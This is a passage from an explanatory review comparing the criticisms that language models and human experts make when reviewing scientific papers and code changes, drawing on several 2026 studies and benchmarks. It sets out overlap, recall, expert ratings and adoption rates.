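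The results also depend on Gemini's judgement. Fifteen experienced researchers rated the same criticisms on 25 papers and agreed with Gemini about validity 78.2% of the time. They agreed much less about which flaws were critical, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.33, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. When a different model was the judge for 150 of the papers, Reviewer2's recall of critical flaws fell from 61% to 51%, but it still ranked first among the automated systems.

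Phan Phuoc Loc and colleagues found that the human reviewers raised a larger share of the critical flaws in rejected papers than in accepted ones, by about five percentage points. None of the automated systems showed a statistically significant difference. One of them, Reviewer2, had a slightly larger difference than the humans, at 5.8 points, but it was not significant because Reviewer2's results varied much more from paper to paper. These results therefore don't justify the researchers' conclusion that the systems apply the same standard to every paper regardless of its merit.

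### Flaw by flaw on two papers

The recall figures don't show how many flaws the humans and Reviewer2 both found. For two papers, Phan Phuoc Loc and colleagues list what each side found.

The first paper, selected for a talk at ICML 2025, proposed a way to train models that still work on data from unfamiliar sources. Three human reviewers and Reviewer2 raised 20 valid flaws, all minor. The humans and Reviewer2 each raised nine that the other missed, and both raised two. Each side therefore raised only two of the 11 flaws (18%) that the other side raised.

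Most of the flaws that only Reviewer2 found came from working through the mathematics. For example, one derivation assumed that the gradients of different parameters, the numbers used to adjust each one, were independent, though in practice they are often correlated. The human reviewers more often compared the paper's claims with its evidence. One pointed out that the paper claimed to learn features that stay the same across data sources but never measured whether they did. Another noted that a central statement about generalisation was only a conjecture.

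The researchers describe this as near-zero overlap. It is far below the 77% of GPT-4's ICLR comments that at least one human had also made, but that figure came from a looser comparison that did not remove invalid comments.

In the second case, four human reviewers and Reviewer2 read a paper on training language models to set up optimisation problems. The humans together contributed 14 of the 28 valid flaws on the list, and Reviewer2 contributed the other 14. Half of the humans' criticisms concerned the experiments, such as the lack of a comparison with standard optimisation software. Reviewer2 wrote more about the limits of the method, including whether it would work on problems with thousands of variables.

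The human and model reviews in this second case clearly differed in emphasis, but the number of flaws they shared is unclear. The summary table gives a combined total of 20 flaws, which would mean that eight were shared. But its totals for the separate topics add up to 28, which would mean that none were.

Phan Phuoc Loc and colleagues chose these two papers to illustrate how human and automated reviews can complement each other. The examples show that a person and a model can find largely different valid flaws in the same paper, but two chosen examples can't establish how often that happens.

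### What people and models write about

Other studies sort the criticisms by topic. Liang and colleagues had people label a random sample of the ICLR comments. GPT-4 commented on the implications of the research 7.27 times as often as humans did, but it was 10.69 times less likely to comment on novelty. It asked for experiments on more datasets 2.19 times as often as humans. Humans were 6.71 times more likely to ask for ablation experiments, which remove one part of a method to see whether that part matters.

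A reviewer can ask for more datasets without understanding much about how a method works, but to ask for a particular ablation they have to identify the part whose contribution is in doubt. This fits Liang and colleagues' observation that GPT-4 struggled to criticise the design of methods in depth, though stronger models may no longer have that difficulty.

*LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 models with human reviewers on 898 papers from NeurIPS 2022, ICLR 2023 and ICLR 2025. The models ranged from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5.4 and included versions of Gemini, Claude, Llama and Qwen. Nearly all of them devoted a smaller share of their criticisms to clarity than people did. The gap was 20.4 percentage points for GPT-5-mini and 15.0 for GPT-5.4. Several models devoted a larger share to reproducibility, meaning whether a paper gives enough detail for others to repeat the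 work. That share was higher than the human one by 13.1 points for GPT-4.1-mini and 10.0 for GPT-5-mini.

The models' instructions may have caused part of this difference. Li and colleagues told each model to assess the paper on six dimensions, including reproducibility, and to label each criticism with its dimension. The human reviewers had written their reviews for the conferences, and the researchers sorted them by dimension afterwards. A model told to assess reproducibility is likely to comment on it.

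Some of the shift could also come from wording. One reviewer might write that it is unclear how the authors trained their system, and another that nobody could repeat the experiment because the training settings are missing. The first comment looks like a criticism of clarity and the second of reproducibility, but both describe the same missing information.

Still, the lower interest in clarity also appears in a study with different instructions. Fichtl and colleagues looked at what reviewers asked authors to do about the weaknesses they named:

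| Recommended action | Humans | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Clarify something | 40% | 28% |
| Revise the text | 16% | 5% |
| Run a new experiment | 21% | 31% |
| Carry out a new analysis | 15% | 30% |
| Cite more work | 4% | 0% |

More than half of the human recommendations were about explanation or wording, compared with a third of GPT-5's. About 60% of GPT-5's recommendations were for new experiments or analyses. Language models may comment less on writing because they have less trouble with badly written papers than people do.

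*How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) used stronger models: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6. Each reviewed 300 submissions to ICLR 2026, of which 100 had been accepted for talks, 100 accepted as posters and 100 rejected, with similar topics in each group. The researchers turned every weakness into a numerical representation of its meaning, used a clustering program to sort the weaknesses by similarity into 14 clusters, and named each cluster after reading its contents.

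Human and model reviews shared several major themes, but models more often complained that a paper compared its method with too few baselines (existing methods that a new one should beat). People more often raised the cost of running a method, perhaps because some have had to pay for computing time, though the study did not test this.

The boundaries between the groups were partly arbitrary. One of the usual statistical guides for choosing the number of groups was inconclusive, and some of the 14 groups were similar. For instance, two concerned limited novelty. Similar criticisms from a person and a model could therefore have been put in different groups.

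Yang, Thelwall and He (2026), in *Beyond Human-Likeness*, classified each criticism by the kind of thinking it involved, not by its subject. They used data from ICLR 2025, which had more than 11,000 submissions. They separated local weaknesses, such as a missing fact or a problem with a procedure, from higher-order ones about a paper's theoretical framing, contribution or acknowledgement of its limits. Human reviewers identified higher-order weaknesses more often, and more of their questions pointed authors towards improvements. The models more often asked for explanations, connected several parts of a paper and set out their arguments explicitly.

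The researchers also tested whether better instructions would remove the difference. For a sample of 600 papers, they used a second prompt to tell the model to focus on what expert reviewers care about, such as the importance of the problem and whether the evidence supported the claims. This narrowed some of the gaps, but its main effect was to make the model connect and argue even more. The wording of the ordinary prompt therefore does not fully explain the difference between people and models.

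### What topic shares can and cannot show

A topic's share of a review depends on everything else in the review, so these results don't show that people find flaws in clarity and models find flaws in reproducibility. Suppose a human makes ten criticisms, three of them about clarity, and a model makes the same ten plus another ten about the experiments. The share for clarity is 30% for the human and 15% for the model, a gap as large as the one for GPT-5.4, even though the model raised every point that the human did. The example is plausible because most of the models in Li and colleagues' study wrote two to three times as many words as the human reviewers.

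Stock phrases distort the shares too. Fichtl and colleagues searched the ICLR reviews for complaints that would fit almost any machine learning paper, such as a request for more analysis of a method's sensitivity to its settings. Llama 4 Scout used each of these phrases in reviews of 9 to 37 of the 50 papers. GPT-5 used each on at most eight papers, and each appeared in at most 14 of the 192 human reviews. A model that routinely asks for sensitivity analysis will have a large share of criticisms about sensitivity, even if it has found no specific problem there.

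Similar topic shares are equally weak evidence that two reviewers found the same flaws. In the *PRISM* data, 93.1% of the critical flaws that people raised concerned methods or experiments, compared with 93.5% for DeepReview. Clarity accounted for only 1.5% and 1.1%, respectively. But people raised only 31% of the critical flaws on the combined list and DeepReview only 35%, so the two could have found entirely different flaws within the same topics. For example, one reviewer might ask for a missing baseline while the other points out that the test data overlap with the training data, and both would count as criticisms of the experiments.

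In the same data, clarity made up 27.2% of the minor flaws that people raised but almost none of the critical ones. If model reviews contain fewer comments on clarity, most of the flaws they leave out may therefore be minor. But an unclear description of a method can hide a serious mistake, and a reviewer who asks for an explanation may be the first to expose it.

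## Model and human reviews of papers, judged by experts, authors and editors

Only someone who knows the field can judge whether a criticism of a paper is right, and they have to read the paper to do it. Kim, Yoon and colleagues, whose matching method was described earlier, had 45 scientists judge 2,960 criticisms this way. Other researchers have asked authors, conference reviewers and former journal editors which reviews they prefer. Preferences are easier to collect, but they are weaker evidence of which flaws each reviewer found.

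### How the scientists judged the criticisms

Of the 82 *Nature*-family papers, 73 came from *Nature Communications*. Kim, Yoon and colleagues chose papers that had public reviews and a manuscript posted online before review, so the models could read the version the human reviewers had read. Thirty-eight of the papers were in the physical sciences, 30 in biology and 14 in the health sciences.

The study used up to three human reviews of each paper and one each from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. The models worked as agents that could open the paper's files, run commands and search the web before writing their reviews. The researchers blocked the publishers' websites so the models could not look up the published paper or its reviews. Only the models were limited to five criticisms per paper, and they also had to support each one with quotations from the paper, its code or an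 outside source.

The scientists, about half of them faculty members, rated papers in their own subfields. They spent 469 hours on 109 assessments, or just over four hours each, and two scientists independently assessed 27 of the papers. They answered up to three questions about each criticism:

1. Is it correct and clearly stated?
2. If so, how significant is it? A score of 2 means that dealing with it would meaningfully improve the paper, 1 means that it is marginal, like a typo, and 0 means that the review would be better without it.
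3. If it is at least marginally significant, does the reviewer give enough evidence for it?

A criticism was "fully positive" if it was correct, scored 2 for significance and had enough evidence. The scientists also picked the best and worst human review of each paper, and the researchers compared the models with both.

### Fewer correct criticisms, but more significant ones

| Reviewer | Correct | Significance if correct (0–2) | Enough evidence | Fully positive |
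|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

About 8% of the top-rated human's criticisms were wrong or unclear, compared with 14% to 18% of the models'. The models were slightly more accurate than the lowest-rated human, but the differences could be due to chance. The models' correct criticisms mattered more, so GPT-5.2's share of fully positive criticisms was 11.6 percentage points higher than the top-rated human's (95% confidence interval 3.0 to 20.3). The other two models' shares did not differ significantly from the top-rated human's.

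The top-rated human is a demanding standard because it is the best of up to three reviewers, chosen separately for each paper. But measuring quality as a share favours short reviews. A person who lists four serious problems and six typos gets a lower share than a model that lists only three serious problems. Kim, Yoon and colleagues describe the limit of five as a stricter bar for the models, though it may have helped the models on this measure by making them choose their strongest points.

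The totals differ considerably from the shares. The scientists gave 544 fully positive ratings to criticisms by the top-rated humans and 259 to criticisms by GPT-5.2, so an author would have received about twice as many useful points from the best human reviewer as from GPT-5.2. This may explain why the scientists' overall verdicts were less favourable to the models. They rated GPT-5.2's review at least as good as the best human one in 48.6% of assessments (interval 38.7% to 58.5%), and the other two models' reviews in just over 30%.

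### How much the reviewers overlapped

Coverage of a human reviewer's criticisms depended on whether a match required the same criticism or only the same target.

| Second reviewer | Same target | Same criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Another human | 43.8% | 25.8% |
| One model | 64.2% | 27.1% |
| Three models together | 83.0% | 46.3% |

A single model repeated about as many of a person's criticisms as another person did (27.1% and 25.8%), although its review was only half as long. The difference means little because the interval for one model is 21.3% to 32.6%. Models were much more likely than people to comment on the same part of the paper, but they often found a different problem there. If an editor had replaced all the human reviewers with the three models, the authors would have received comments on most of the same passages but heard about fewer than half of the same problems (interval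 39.4% to 53.9%).

Coverage was higher for the best human criticisms. One model raised 36.3% of the criticisms that the scientists rated fully positive, and the three models together raised 59.2% (interval 50.2% to 69.1%). Without the human reviewers, authors would have missed the other 41% or so, which were valid and significant.

Together, the three models covered fewer human criticisms than their separate results suggest. If each had independently covered 27% of a person's criticisms, the three would have covered about 61% together, but they covered 46%. They tended to repeat the same human points, and their criticisms were also similar overall. Two criticisms from different models matched in 20.9% of pairs (interval 16.2% to 25.4%), compared with 5.1% for a human and a model and 3.4% for two humans. The last two figures are too uncertain to rank, as explained earlier, but the figure for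 models is clearly higher than both.

### The points that no human raised

Of the models' criticisms, 26.0% (interval 15.9% to 34.5%) were new, meaning that no human reviewer had raised them. The scientists judged 81.8% of the new criticisms correct, close to the 84.4% for criticisms that a human had also made. Among the correct criticisms, they gave the top score for significance to 57.6% of the new ones and 63.5% of the others.

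A model review contained 4.2 criticisms on average, of which about one was new. Just under half of the new criticisms were rated fully positive, or roughly one valuable new criticism for every two model reviews.

An extra human reviewer would probably have added more new criticisms. If one person covers 25.8% of another's criticisms, two people can cover at most about 52%, so at least 48% of a third reviewer's points would be new, or about four of the 8.8 criticisms in an average human review. This comparison is slightly unfair to the models, because the researchers checked the models' criticisms against up to three human reviews instead of two. It also ignores quality, since some of the human reviewer's new points would be wrong or trivial. Still, 26% is a low rate of new criticisms compared with that of human reviewers, who mostly raise different points from one another.

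The 26% also depends heavily on the automatic matching and its correction. The matching compared each model criticism with about 25 human ones. Before correction, it would have wrongly matched about 56% of the really new criticisms to at least one of them, which helps explain the wide interval.

Of the scientists' 132 comments on the models' strengths, 45 praised their attention to statistics and method and 28 their reading of the submitted code. For example, GPT-5.2 pointed out an apparent inconsistency in a paper on calculating quantum wavefunctions with neural networks. The main text described a product of two determinants, one for each direction of electron spin, but the algorithm appeared to multiply two identical ones, and the code allowed for more than one version. Readers could not tell which version the authors had used. No other reviewer had checked this. The scientist who rated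 the criticism said they did not regularly read code when reviewing because it took too long. Human reviewers may therefore miss such flaws through lack of time rather than because the flaws are hard for them to see.

### How far the ratings can be trusted

Two scientists who rated the same criticism agreed on whether it was correct 85.8% of the time. The raters called most of the criticisms correct, so they would often agree by chance, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was only 0.28. If both raters were equally strict, these figures imply that each called about 11% of the criticisms incorrect, and that when one did so, the other agreed only a little over a third of the time. Kim, Yoon and colleagues prefer Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to such lopsided ratings and was 0.82, but the specialists still often disagreed about which criticisms were wrong.

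The scientists agreed on the three-level significance score only 59.9% of the time, and the models' advantage over the top-rated human rests largely on that score. Random disagreement would tend to hide a real difference, but a shared bias could create a false one. The models' criticisms had a distinctive format, a claim followed by quotations and comments, so the scientists could probably tell which ones came from a model. A well-documented complaint may also seem more important than the same complaint made in a single sentence.

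The sample includes only papers that were eventually published, so it leaves out any that were rejected for their flaws. In the earlier ICLR comparisons, people and models agreed more on rejected papers, so the overlap at these journals might be higher across all submissions. The papers appeared between January 2020 and October 2025, so the models may have seen some of the published versions or reviews in training. Blocking the publishers' websites would not prevent this.

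### Later models on PeerReview Bench

Kim, Yoon and colleagues turned the ratings for 78 of the papers into an automatic test, PeerReview Bench, because repeating 469 hours of expert work for each new model would be impractical. The test measures recall, the share of fully positive human criticisms that the model also raises, and precision, the share of the model's criticisms that another language model judges fully positive.

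| Model | Recall | Precision | Criticisms per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.0% | 71.5% | 4.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.4% | 75.5% | 4.4 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 37.7% | 53.4% | 4.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 35.5% | 76.8% | 4.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 32.3% | 88.9% | 4.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 26.6% | 93.8% | 3.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.9% | 59.6% | 3.3 |

Newer models did not reliably cover more of the human criticisms. Claude Opus 4.7 scored about the same as Opus 4.5, while GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored below the versions they replaced. They also wrote fewer criticisms, which explains part of the drop. When the researchers raised GPT-5.4's limit from five criticisms to 15, it averaged 7.4 and its recall rose to 42.3%, with no loss of precision. All these models date from before June 2026, and the current leading models may do better.

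A model with low recall on this test could still find most serious flaws. The answer key contains only points that human reviewers made, so a model that found five serious flaws no human reviewer had noticed, and nothing else, would score zero. The test also has no human baseline. A second human reviewer would fall far short of 100%, since people cover only about a quarter of one another's criticisms, though perhaps more of the good ones.

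### What authors and reviewers thought at AAAI

The largest survey of opinion comes from AAAI, which added a clearly labelled model review to the human reviews of all 22,977 papers in full review for its 2026 conference, at a cost of less than $1 per paper. Biswas and colleagues then asked authors, reviewers and senior committee members to rate individual human and model reviews by agreeing or disagreeing with statements on a scale from −2 to 2, and received 5,834 responses.

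| Quality of the review | Advantage of model reviews |
|---|---|
| Identifying technical errors | +0.67 |
| Raising points not previously considered | +0.61 |
| Suggesting improvements to presentation | +0.54 |
| Suggesting improvements to research design | +0.49 |
| Thoroughness | +0.48 |
| Avoiding unhelpful or wrong suggestions | −0.11 |
| Avoiding technical errors of its own | −0.22 |
| Not overemphasising minor issues | −0.38 |

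Model reviews scored higher than human reviews on six of the nine qualities in the survey, and authors favoured them more strongly than reviewers and committee members did. Overall, 53.9% of respondents found the model reviews useful and 20.2% did not. In 320 written comments, the most common complaint was that the model was poor at judging a paper's novelty, significance and likely impact. Respondents also complained of nitpicking, excessive length, factual misreadings and a shallow grasp of particular fields.

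The respondents were volunteers. Only 575 responses came from authors rating a model review, so they cover at most 2.5% of the papers. They all knew which reviews came from the model, and enthusiasm or hostility towards AI may have affected the ratings. The model review had no score or recommendation, so authors had less reason to resent it than a human review that recommended rejection. But authors whose papers were accepted also rated the model reviews as more thorough than the human ones.

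Biswas and colleagues tested the same system on 783 errors that a language model had planted in papers from the previous year's conference. For comparison, they asked a model to review each paper with a single prompt.

| Part of the paper with the planted error | Single prompt | AAAI system |
|---|---|---|
| Story (how the paper frames its problem) | 35% | 67% |
| Presentation | 42% | 57% |
| Evaluations | 52% | 75% |
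| Correctness | 61% | 76% |
| Significance | 26% | 45% |
| All errors | 43% | 64% |

The system did worst on errors about significance, which fits the most common complaint in the survey. The pass devoted to significance detected 53% of them, but the system dropped some of these findings when it combined and edited them into the finished review. The test shows how much a more elaborate system helps, but not whether the system beats people, because no human reviewers took it.

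### Paid experts against Claude

A much more one-sided result appeared in October 2026 in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026), which compared model reviews with 134 human reviews of 124 manuscripts, mostly in the social sciences. The human reviews came from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that gives authors feedback before they submit a paper to a journal. It pays outside specialists to read the whole manuscript and write at least one and a half to two pages of constructive advice. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the quality of their human review as high or very high.

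Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each manuscript twice, once with the same instructions as the human reviewers and no tools, and once with a specially written prompt and web search, which it used 12.4 times per review on average. GPT-5.5 then compared the human and model reviews without seeing who had written them. It judged each pair in both orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 preferred it both times (Dolan, 2026, *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*).

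The version with web search won 132 of the 134 comparisons, and the other two had no consistent winner, according to EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026). Three former journal editors also compared ten pairs each and chose the model's review in 26 of 30 judgments. Turner notes in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (2026) that the editors did not know a model had written one review in each pair.

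GPT-5.5 also scored the reviews from 0 to 10. A Chinese news article, Sina's *人类审稿被AI一波团灭！哈佛派出最强专家，错误率高达3倍* (2026), gives averages of 8.7 for Claude and 6.0 for the humans. The gap was widest on figures and tables (7.57 to 2.95) and on missing sources (9.55 to 4.73). Many human reviewers did not comment on the figures. Without web search, Claude won only 62% of the comparisons on sources. Part of its lead therefore came from tasks that many human reviewers skipped or that web search makes easy.

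King and Worthington also had a model check statements in the reviews against the manuscripts. Errors turned up in 152 of 956 checks on the human reviews (15.9%) and in 57 of 1,039 checks on the reviews Claude wrote without tools (5.5%). Sina reports that people rechecked 90 of these verdicts and agreed with 87, and that the other three had wrongly counted against Claude.

This seems to contradict Kim, Yoon and colleagues, who found that the best human reviewers were more accurate than the models, but the two studies counted different things as errors. King and Worthington counted a statement as wrong only if the manuscript contained evidence against it, such as a robustness test that the reviewer had said was missing. A specialist could also reject a criticism because the reviewer misunderstood how the field works, even if nothing in the manuscript contradicted it. Claude Opus 4.8 is also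 newer than the models the 45 scientists assessed, and the papers came from different fields. The results are consistent if current models misread papers less often than people do but still misjudge what matters in a specialised field. Testing that would require specialists to rate the rapidPeer reviews.

### Objections to the judges

Li objects that GPT-5.5 was a poor judge because language models think alike. King and Worthington tried to guard against this by using a judge from a different company. They also had Claude rewrite all the human reviews in its own style without changing the arguments. According to Sina, the rewritten reviews still won no comparisons, and their average score fell from 5.93 to 5.87. The model reviews also won all 44 comparisons between reviews of similar length, and more than 90% of comparisons when the researchers swapped the roles of Claude and GPT.

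These checks make it unlikely that Claude won through style or length alone, but they can't rule out that the models prefer the same kinds of criticism. In Kim, Yoon and colleagues' data, criticisms from different companies' models matched four times as often as those from a human and a model, so GPT-5.5 may have preferred Claude's points because it would have made the same ones. The checks wouldn't detect this, because rewriting a human review in Claude's style doesn't change which points it makes, and swapping two models with the same preferences would give the same result.

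The editors' verdicts avoid this problem, but the editors had not read the manuscripts, and Li argues that they therefore could not properly judge the scientific depth of the reviews. Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, adds that they were probably not specialists in the papers' topics. A confident, detailed criticism can look excellent to someone who doesn't know that the paper already deals with it. The three editors also made only 30 judgments in total.

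Sina emphasizes that the editors agreed with GPT-5.5 87% of the time but with one another only 80% of the time, but this does not show that GPT-5.5 is a reliable judge. A judge that always chose the model's review would also agree with the editors 87% of the time, because they chose it 26 times out of 30. Two editors who each chose it 87% of the time at random would agree with each other about 77% of the time, close to the actual 80%. The editors clearly preferred the model reviews, but they hardly agreed about when the human review was better.

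Erz also objects to the study's design. A language model produced the categories for comparing the reviews. King and Worthington consulted experts about these categories but did not measure how closely they matched categories that people would choose. Erz adds that almost all the papers were quantitative, whereas King and Worthington describe a range that includes purely qualitative work. Erz credits them with many careful checks and accepts that models are excellent at reviewing papers.

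The closest reply to the complaint that the judge had not seen the papers is a later check that Dolan describes. GPT-5.5 received the full manuscript along with the two reviews and still preferred the model's review in at least 132 of the 134 pairs. This answers the complaint only for the model judge, because no specialist who had studied the manuscripts replaced the editors.

Smaller studies with human judges have had mixed results. Li reports that Lemberger and colleagues (2026) asked authors to rate reviews, and the authors preferred the human ones on everything except clarity and politeness. King and Worthington describe a study by Zancanaro and colleagues (2026) in which two editors at a cardiology journal rated reviews of 40 manuscripts without knowing which were model-written. The editors rated reviews by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini higher than human ones on five of seven criteria.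 King and Worthington also cite a study of 119 *BMJ Open* articles in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. The studies differ in their models, fields and judges, so the mixed results are not surprising. Authors know their papers best but have a reason to dislike reviews that ask for more work.

### Why a preferred review need not find different flaws

Suppose a paper has ten flaws and a human reviewer names five of them in short, blunt sentences. One model names the same five, cites the relevant pages and suggests a fix for each. A second model writes a poorly organised review that names only three flaws, two of which the human missed. Most editors would rate the first model's review the highest of the three, but it adds no new flaws to the human's list, while the second model's review adds two.

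Ratings measure how complete, clear and useful a review is on its own, not whether it fills gaps in another review. The AAAI model reviews scored highly on "raising points not previously considered", but the other reviewers may have raised those points too.

Respondents to the AAAI survey also compared the two kinds of review directly, and their answers were less favourable to the model. Only 34.4% of authors agreed that the model's review raised important points missing from the human reviews, while 37.6% disagreed. Among reviewers and committee members, 46.6% agreed that it had found problems a person would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it had missed points a person would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said that it had changed their view of the paper. Although these answers are impressions rather than counts of flaws, they fit the scientists' ratings of the *Nature*-family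 papers, where models missed many good human criticisms and added a few of their own.

King and Worthington's reviews could provide a better test if specialists split the 134 pairs into individual criticisms, checked each one against the manuscript and counted the valid points that appear in both reviews. The ten manuscripts with two human reviews would also provide a small baseline for how much two well-paid experts' criticisms overlap.

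## Comments by models and humans in working code review

A specialist needs several hours to judge the criticisms of a single paper. Code review produces a rough judgement of each comment without extra work, because the developer either acts on it or doesn't. Three studies from 2026 used records of these decisions to compare people's comments with those of models. But in everyday work, people and models often review the same change and can read each other's comments. A person who sees that a model has already reported a bug has little reason to repeat it, so people and models probably look less alike in these records than they would if they worked separately.

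### What a pull request records

A pull request on GitHub contains a history of its review as well as the changed lines. Reviewers can comment on particular lines and include replacement code that the author can apply directly. GitHub stores the account name and time of each comment, the commits (saved sets of edits) that followed, and whether the project merged the change. Researchers can use these records to work out who commented, on what, and whether the author acted on the comment.

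The review record does not include flaws that nobody mentioned, so it can't be used to count the flaws that both humans and models missed. Account names are also imperfect evidence of who wrote a comment, since a developer can post a model's comment as their own.

### What agents and people comment on

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of the three studies. It covers 278,790 conversations about specific lines of code in 300 open-source projects, dating from 2022 to November 2025. People started 123,393 of them and AI agents started the rest. GPT-4.1-mini sorted the opening comments by purpose. A researcher checked 383 of these comments, and the model's labels agreed closely with the researcher's.

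Over 95% of the agents' comments suggested an improvement or reported a defect. About half of the human comments suggested improvements. When people reviewed human-written code, 31% of their comments were questions about what the code did or why the author had written it that way. Another 4% to 6% shared knowledge about the project, such as where to find an existing file to copy from.

These categories describe a comment's purpose, not the flaw that prompted it. One reviewer asked why the author was removing an object from the tests. That counts as a question, but it may be a polite way to report a mistake. An agent that noticed the same thing would probably have called it a defect and offered a fix. Agents did both, without asking anything, in 87.7% of their comments on human-written code, compared with 31.3% for people.

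### Which suggestions authors adopted

Zhong and colleagues also tracked 113,684 comments that contained replacement code. They counted a suggestion as adopted if a later commit changed the same line to something closer to the suggested code than to the original, nobody reversed the edit, and the project merged the pull request.

| Type of suggestion | By humans | Adopted | By agents | Adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
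| Code improvement | 20,166 | 59.2% | 53,501 | 16.8% |
| Defect | 616 | 53.7% | 33,019 | 16.7% |
| All types | 25,673 | 56.5% | 88,011 | 16.6% |

The gap is about as large within each type as it is overall, so differences in the kinds of change that agents and people suggest do not explain it. But agents made more than three times as many suggestions. Multiplying the totals by the adoption rates gives about 14,600 adopted suggestions from agents and 14,500 from people. Authors did not adopt about 73,000 suggestions from agents and 11,000 from people. The agents also had less time to make suggestions, because the researchers counted a product's reviews only from the date it gained agent features, which for GitHub Copilot was May 2025.

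About 5,500 of the agents' suggestions about defects were adopted, compared with about 330 from people. The count for people leaves out defects they reported only in words. These were presumably the majority, because people included replacement code in only a fifth of their conversations.

When Zhong and colleagues used a broader measure, counting any later edit that dealt with the comment, 47.6% of human comments on human-written code led directly to a change, compared with 24.5% of agents' comments. By this measure, authors were about twice as likely to act on a human comment, down from more than three times as likely by the narrower measure.

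### Security and best practices at Meta

Maddila, Rashik and colleagues (2026), in *From Code Review to Code Critique*, made a similar comparison inside Meta. They used a language model to label comments with six themes. The 2,000 comments in the human sample came from a collection of comments that code authors had changed their code in response to. The main model sample contained 2,000 comments by Meta's AI reviewer, whether or not anyone had acted on them. A separate set contained 712 AI comments that engineers had received well, replied to and acted on.

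| Theme | Human comments acted on | All model comments | Model comments acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness and reliability | 44.4% | 25.5% | 46.1% |
| Code quality and maintainability | 19.2% | 22.9% | 19.0% |
| Security | 19.1% | 2.0% | 20.1% |
| Best practices and standards | 7.2% | 30.8% | 3.5% |
| Performance and efficiency | 6.6% | 2.7% | 8.1% |
| Code design | 3.6% | 16.2% | 3.3% |

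The differences in topic between the model's comments and the human reviewers' almost disappear when both lists contain only comments that authors acted on. The first two columns suggest that the model neglected security and wrote far too much about best practices, such as project conventions and documentation, but only the human list in those columns is filtered this way. Human reviewers may also have made many remarks about best practices that nobody acted on, and the collection would have left them out.

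Maddila and colleagues conclude that the gap comes from what the model writes, not from what engineers will accept. Their data support only part of this conclusion. If the two model samples came from the same stream of comments, a security comment was about ten times as likely as the average comment to pass the filter, and a best-practice comment about a ninth as likely. On that assumption, nearly half of the model's comments (47.0%) were about best practices or code design, the two themes that engineers acted on far less often than average. An unfiltered sample of human reviewers' comments would be needed to tell whether they do better in this respect.

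As with reviews of papers, shares also say nothing about totals, and the study does not report how many comments each side wrote.

### Files that instruct coding agents

Many projects now include files such as `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md` that tell coding agents, in ordinary language, which commands to run and which conventions to follow. A mistake in one can affect everything an agent later writes for the project, and no standard test exists to catch it. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, collected 2,870 pull requests that changed such files in 2,246 projects. Only 792 (27.6%) received a comment raising any concern about the instructions.

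The researchers sorted the concerns into 16 kinds without seeing who had written each comment. The table shows some of these kinds as shares of all the comments each side made on the files.

| Concern | Human comments | Model comments |
|---|---|---|
| Something is missing | 24.6% | 5.4% |
| A stated fact is wrong | 7.8% | 2.5% |
| The content is trivial | 5.6% | 0.4% |
| The rule should not exist | 3.9% | 0.2% |
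| Security | 1.6% | 1.8% |
| A command or link does not work | 5.1% | 8.2% |
| The file contradicts itself or the project | 4.5% | 11.6% |
| Formatting, spelling or layout | 2.8% | 19.0% |

Comments that raised no concern made up 26% of the human comments, mostly bare approvals, and 43% of the models', mostly summaries of the change. Leaving them out makes the contrast in the table slightly sharper. About a third of the remaining human comments are about something missing, compared with 9% of the models', while formatting accounts for about 4% of the human comments and 33% of the models'.

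The difference could still come from how projects had set up their tools. To test this, Yang and colleagues had three agents review 446 of the pull requests again, with access to the full repository as it stood at the time. They compared the agents' reviews with 1,912 concerns that human reviewers had raised and two coders had checked. Two other people judged whether each agent had raised the same concerns, and had to quote the matching passage from its review whenever they counted a match.

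| Kind of concern | Number | OpenCode | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 551 | 4.9% | 4.5% | 3.4% |
| Missing, vague or repeated content | 835 | 4.2% | 3.4% | 0.6% |
| How agents load and use the file | 137 | 3.6% | 3.6% | 0.7% |
| Whether the content belongs there | 370 | 2.2% | 1.6% | 0.3% |
| Formatting | 76 | 2.6% | 0% | 0% |
| All concerns | 1,912 | 3.9% | 3.2% | 1.3% |

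Some concerns belong to two groups, so the group counts add up to more than the total. OpenCode ran on DeepSeek V4 Pro, Claude Code on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Codex on GPT-5.5. Together they found 132 concerns, or 6.9%.

All three agents missed the same 93.1% of concerns, although Yang and colleagues write that the agents missed largely different ones. The few concerns they found mostly differed, with 105 of the 132 found by only one agent. But with recall this low, little overlap is expected even by chance. If the agents had found concerns independently, they would have found a combined 8.3% or so, rather than 6.9%, so their findings overlapped slightly more than expected by chance.

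The missed concerns often mattered to the people who wrote the changes. Where the outcome was known, they had acted on 71% of the concerns that all three agents missed and 55% of those that at least one agent caught. Yang and colleagues caution that they had treated an author's action as one sign that a concern was valid, which would raise both percentages. The effect must be small, because their checks removed only 25 of 1,987 concerns. The 55% is less certain because it is based on at most 132 concerns, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the 16-point gap.

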